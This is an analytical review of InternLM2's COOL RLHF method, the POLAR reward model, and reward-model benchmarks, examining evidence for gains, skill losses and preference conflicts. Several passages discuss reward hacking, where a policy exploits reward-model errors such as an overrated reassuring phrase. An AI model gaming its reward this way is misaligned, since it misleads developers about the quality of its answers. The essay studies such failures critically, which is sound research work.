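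The gains are too large to be chance. On CompassArena's 520 questions, the 20B model's improvement is about six standard errors. The evidence for a fall on IFEval's 541 prompts is weaker, since the drop is about two standard errors at 20B and less than one at 7B.

RLHF harmed only some of the models' abilities. Scores on CIBench, which tests data analysis in code notebooks, rose by 9 points at both sizes, and exam results hardly changed. Code tasks accounted for 59 per cent of the LongBench loss at 7B and 65 per cent at 20B. The LongBench scores fell even though Cai and colleagues had mixed pre-training text into PPO to preserve existing skills.

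If a policy scores higher with judges but lower on rule-based checks, it could be exploiting its reward model, or it could have learned to write better answers while following exact instructions less closely. Results from several checkpoints would help to distinguish these explanations, or at least show whether stopping earlier would have kept most of the gain without the loss. Cai and colleagues report results only for the selected checkpoint at each model size, and they don't report how far its policy had moved from the SFT model.

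They don't report the answers' lengths either. GPT-4 Turbo favoured wordy answers in the MultiPref data, so some of the improvement on AlpacaEval and CompassArena may come from longer answers.

AlignBench's breakdown into eight kinds of task is the nearest thing to a result by condition. All eight scores rose after RLHF at both model sizes. At 20B, the smallest gain was in mathematics, from 4.28 to 5.38, and the largest was in language, from 5.34 to 7.65. This is good evidence that RLHF did not improve some of these tasks at the expense of others, but it doesn't show how different groups of people would rate the answers.

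The most serious gap is that none of the tests of the trained policies measures harmlessness, even though Cai and colleagues present COOL RLHF as a way to reconcile it with helpfulness. A policy that became more helpful by becoming less careful could have produced the same results.

The comparison is also between RLHF and no RLHF, so it can't show what the conditions or the three rounds contributed. An ordinary reward model and a single round of PPO might have raised the scores just as much. The only ablation of the conditions measured the reward model's accuracy on stored pairs, before any policy was trained on its scores.

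### Replications and successors

Other researchers have much of what they would need to fill these gaps. InternLM released the SFT checkpoints so that others could study the effect of RLHF, and it has also published the reward model in three sizes, along with code for its training techniques. But nobody appears to have published an independent replication of COOL RLHF or an ablation of the full scheme. Collecting human comparisons over three rounds would be the expensive part of such work.

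The closest test comes from the same laboratory. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the released InternLM2 reward models as baselines and trained four chat models against them with PPO. The table shows the average over 20 benchmarks and the score for coding alone.

| Policy | Average, start | Average, 7B reward model | Average, 20B reward model | Coding, start | Coding, 7B reward model | Coding, 20B reward model |
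|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 70.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 85.8 |

The average scores barely moved, but scores on individual types of task changed a lot in both directions. With the 7B reward model, scores on general tasks rose for all four policies (from 15.6 to 25.4 for Llama). Mathematics scores fell for all four, and coding scores fell for three. InternLM2's own results had a similar split between open-ended answers and some checkable tasks.

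This experiment shows that the reward model alone doesn't keep a new policy from losing skills. It used ordinary PPO with a finished reward model, so it doesn't test COOL RLHF's online rounds. It may not test the conditional prompts either, since InternLM left them out of its own benchmark runs for these models.

Dou and colleagues propose a different kind of reward model, POLAR, which scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. In pre-training, POLAR sees two answers from one language model, A₁ and A₂, and one answer from another, B. It learns to minimise

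−log sigmoid(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

so that answers from the same model score higher together. People then rank three answers to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to give the second-best a higher score than the worst. When a policy trains on POLAR's scores, it earns more for answers that resemble the reference in the ways people care about.

The team removed components and then trained policies, a test missing from the evidence for COOL RLHF. These are the average scores of InternLM3 8B after training with each version of the 7B reward model.

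| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, no RLHF | 56.5 |
| No pre-training and no reference answers | 59.7 |
| No pre-training | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning the policy directly on the same reference answers gave 56.4, so copying those answers does not explain the gain. The table has only one result for each version, so it can't show where any of them would start to fail as optimisation increases.

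POLAR also changes where developers settle preference conflicts, moving the decision into the reference answers. The policy gets more reward for caution if the reference answer to the painkiller question is cautious, and more for detail if it is detailed. Whoever supplies the references therefore has as much control over these conflicts as someone who writes conditions, but has to exercise it one prompt at a time.

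The laboratory adopted POLAR for its next large model, *Intern-S1* (2025), where it supplies the reward for open-ended chat, while rules and a verifier model score tasks with checkable answers. A randomly chosen language model wrote each reference, so that model's habits could determine how the policy handles a conflict. The developers then averaged the weights of several checkpoints that scored highest on the full evaluation set. If the published scores come from that set, they are probably somewhat too high, for the reason given above.

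Later reports from the laboratory concentrate on other rewards. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) discusses how to keep reinforcement learning stable in a trillion-parameter model and doesn't mention a preference reward model. It uses an idea close to COOL RLHF's conditions. Mixing scientific and general training data had caused conflicts, so the developers put different system prompts before the two kinds of data. These prompts go to the model itself, while COOL RLHF's go to the reward model. The developers write that the prompts reduced the conflicts but give no comparison with and without them.

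*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable objectives, separate training for agents that use tools, and a final stage that combines the resulting skills in one model. The laboratory seems to have stopped using COOL RLHF. This is weak evidence against the method, because the laboratory's newer models focus on science and agent tasks, where programs can check many of the answers.

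### One gold reward cannot show a conflict

Most controlled evidence on reward hacking comes from experiments that use a gold reward model in place of people. These experiments assume that people have one consistent preference. Ono and colleagues, for example, assume a true reward function that mirrors human preference. This assumption makes overoptimisation easy to measure, because quality is a single number. It also excludes conflicting preferences, the other problem that COOL RLHF addresses.

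Flipping some of the gold model's labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce that problem. Random flips make the proxy less accurate, but everyone still wants the same answers. In a real conflict, one group consistently prefers answers that another group rejects. Averaging two groups into one gold score doesn't help either. If a policy's score rises by 1 point for 60 per cent of people and falls by 1 point for the other 40 per cent, the average rises by 0.2, which counts as an improvement.

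Researchers could fix this with fairly modest resources by using two gold models, one trained on preferences from annotators who want detail and the other on preferences from annotators who want caution. The two models would label the training pairs in a 60/40 mix. The researchers would then train one proxy on the pooled labels alone and another that is also given the standard behind each label. They would optimise a policy against each proxy and plot both gold scores at every KL level. The policy optimised against the second proxy would also need to be given the standard as input.

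If conditioning works, each gold score should rise under its own condition and stay high for longer than with pooling. If the policy finds a feature that the conditional reward model overrates under both conditions, both gold scores will eventually fall. This experiment would test conflict and hacking together, which neither the gold-reward experiments nor InternLM2's results do.

Such a simulation would still be easier than using labels from real people, because the gold models' preferences would never change and every label would come with the right condition. A scheme that fails in simulation is unlikely to work with people, but one that passes still needs the human test.

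### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Training a policy is expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. A typical benchmark contains fixed answers with known rankings and measures how often the reward model ranks them correctly. On RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, the InternLM2 reward models scored 80.6, 86.6 and 89.5, from smallest to largest.

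Accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure how a reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose two reward models each get 100 out of 1,000 pairs wrong. The first model's errors have nothing in common, while the second's all favour answers that open with the same reassuring phrase. Both models score 90%, but a policy can exploit the second by using the phrase every time.

InternLM2's 20B reward model scored 95.7 on RewardBench's reasoning section, which includes choosing between correct and faulty code. But when Dou and colleagues trained Llama on its scores, Llama's coding result fell by 12 points.

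Studies have reached different conclusions about whether reward models with higher benchmark scores give better results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that its own scores correlated positively with the performance of PPO-trained policies and with the gains from best-of-N on code and mathematics.

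*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with their results in both best-of-N sampling and PPO. The benchmark uses new prompts from people and has the reward model pick the best of four answers. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results, but the paper describes them only as a helpful signal for PPO. This difference makes sense because best-of-N selects from answers the starting model already gives, while PPO can move the policy to answers unlike any in the benchmark.

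The same work found that a reward model should come from the same family of base models as the policy. Otherwise the trained policy can be much worse, even if the reward model tops the benchmark. The results from Dou and colleagues fit this. They compared InternLM2's 7B reward model with an 8B model from another developer, Skywork. Training with the InternLM2 model gave a coding score 4 points higher on the InternLM policy but 8 points lower on the Llama policy, so no single ranking of the two reward models could have predicted both results.

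Dou and colleagues also found that a better reward model may not score higher on benchmarks. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR predicted people's preferences about equally well, but Llama averaged 52.7 after training with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. Versions without pre-training were also competitive on preference tests but clearly worse when used as rewards in training.

Tests of conditional reward models have the same limitation. Ghate and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, measures whether a reward model can follow a user's profile when choosing between two finished answers. A high score wouldn't show that the reward model still follows the profile once training pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

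Benchmarks are still useful for ruling out weak reward models. A developer could narrow ten candidates to the three with the best overall scores that also pass the swap test, preferably including one from the policy's own family. They would then train the actual SFT model against each of the three for a short run and have people compare the answers at two or three KL levels.
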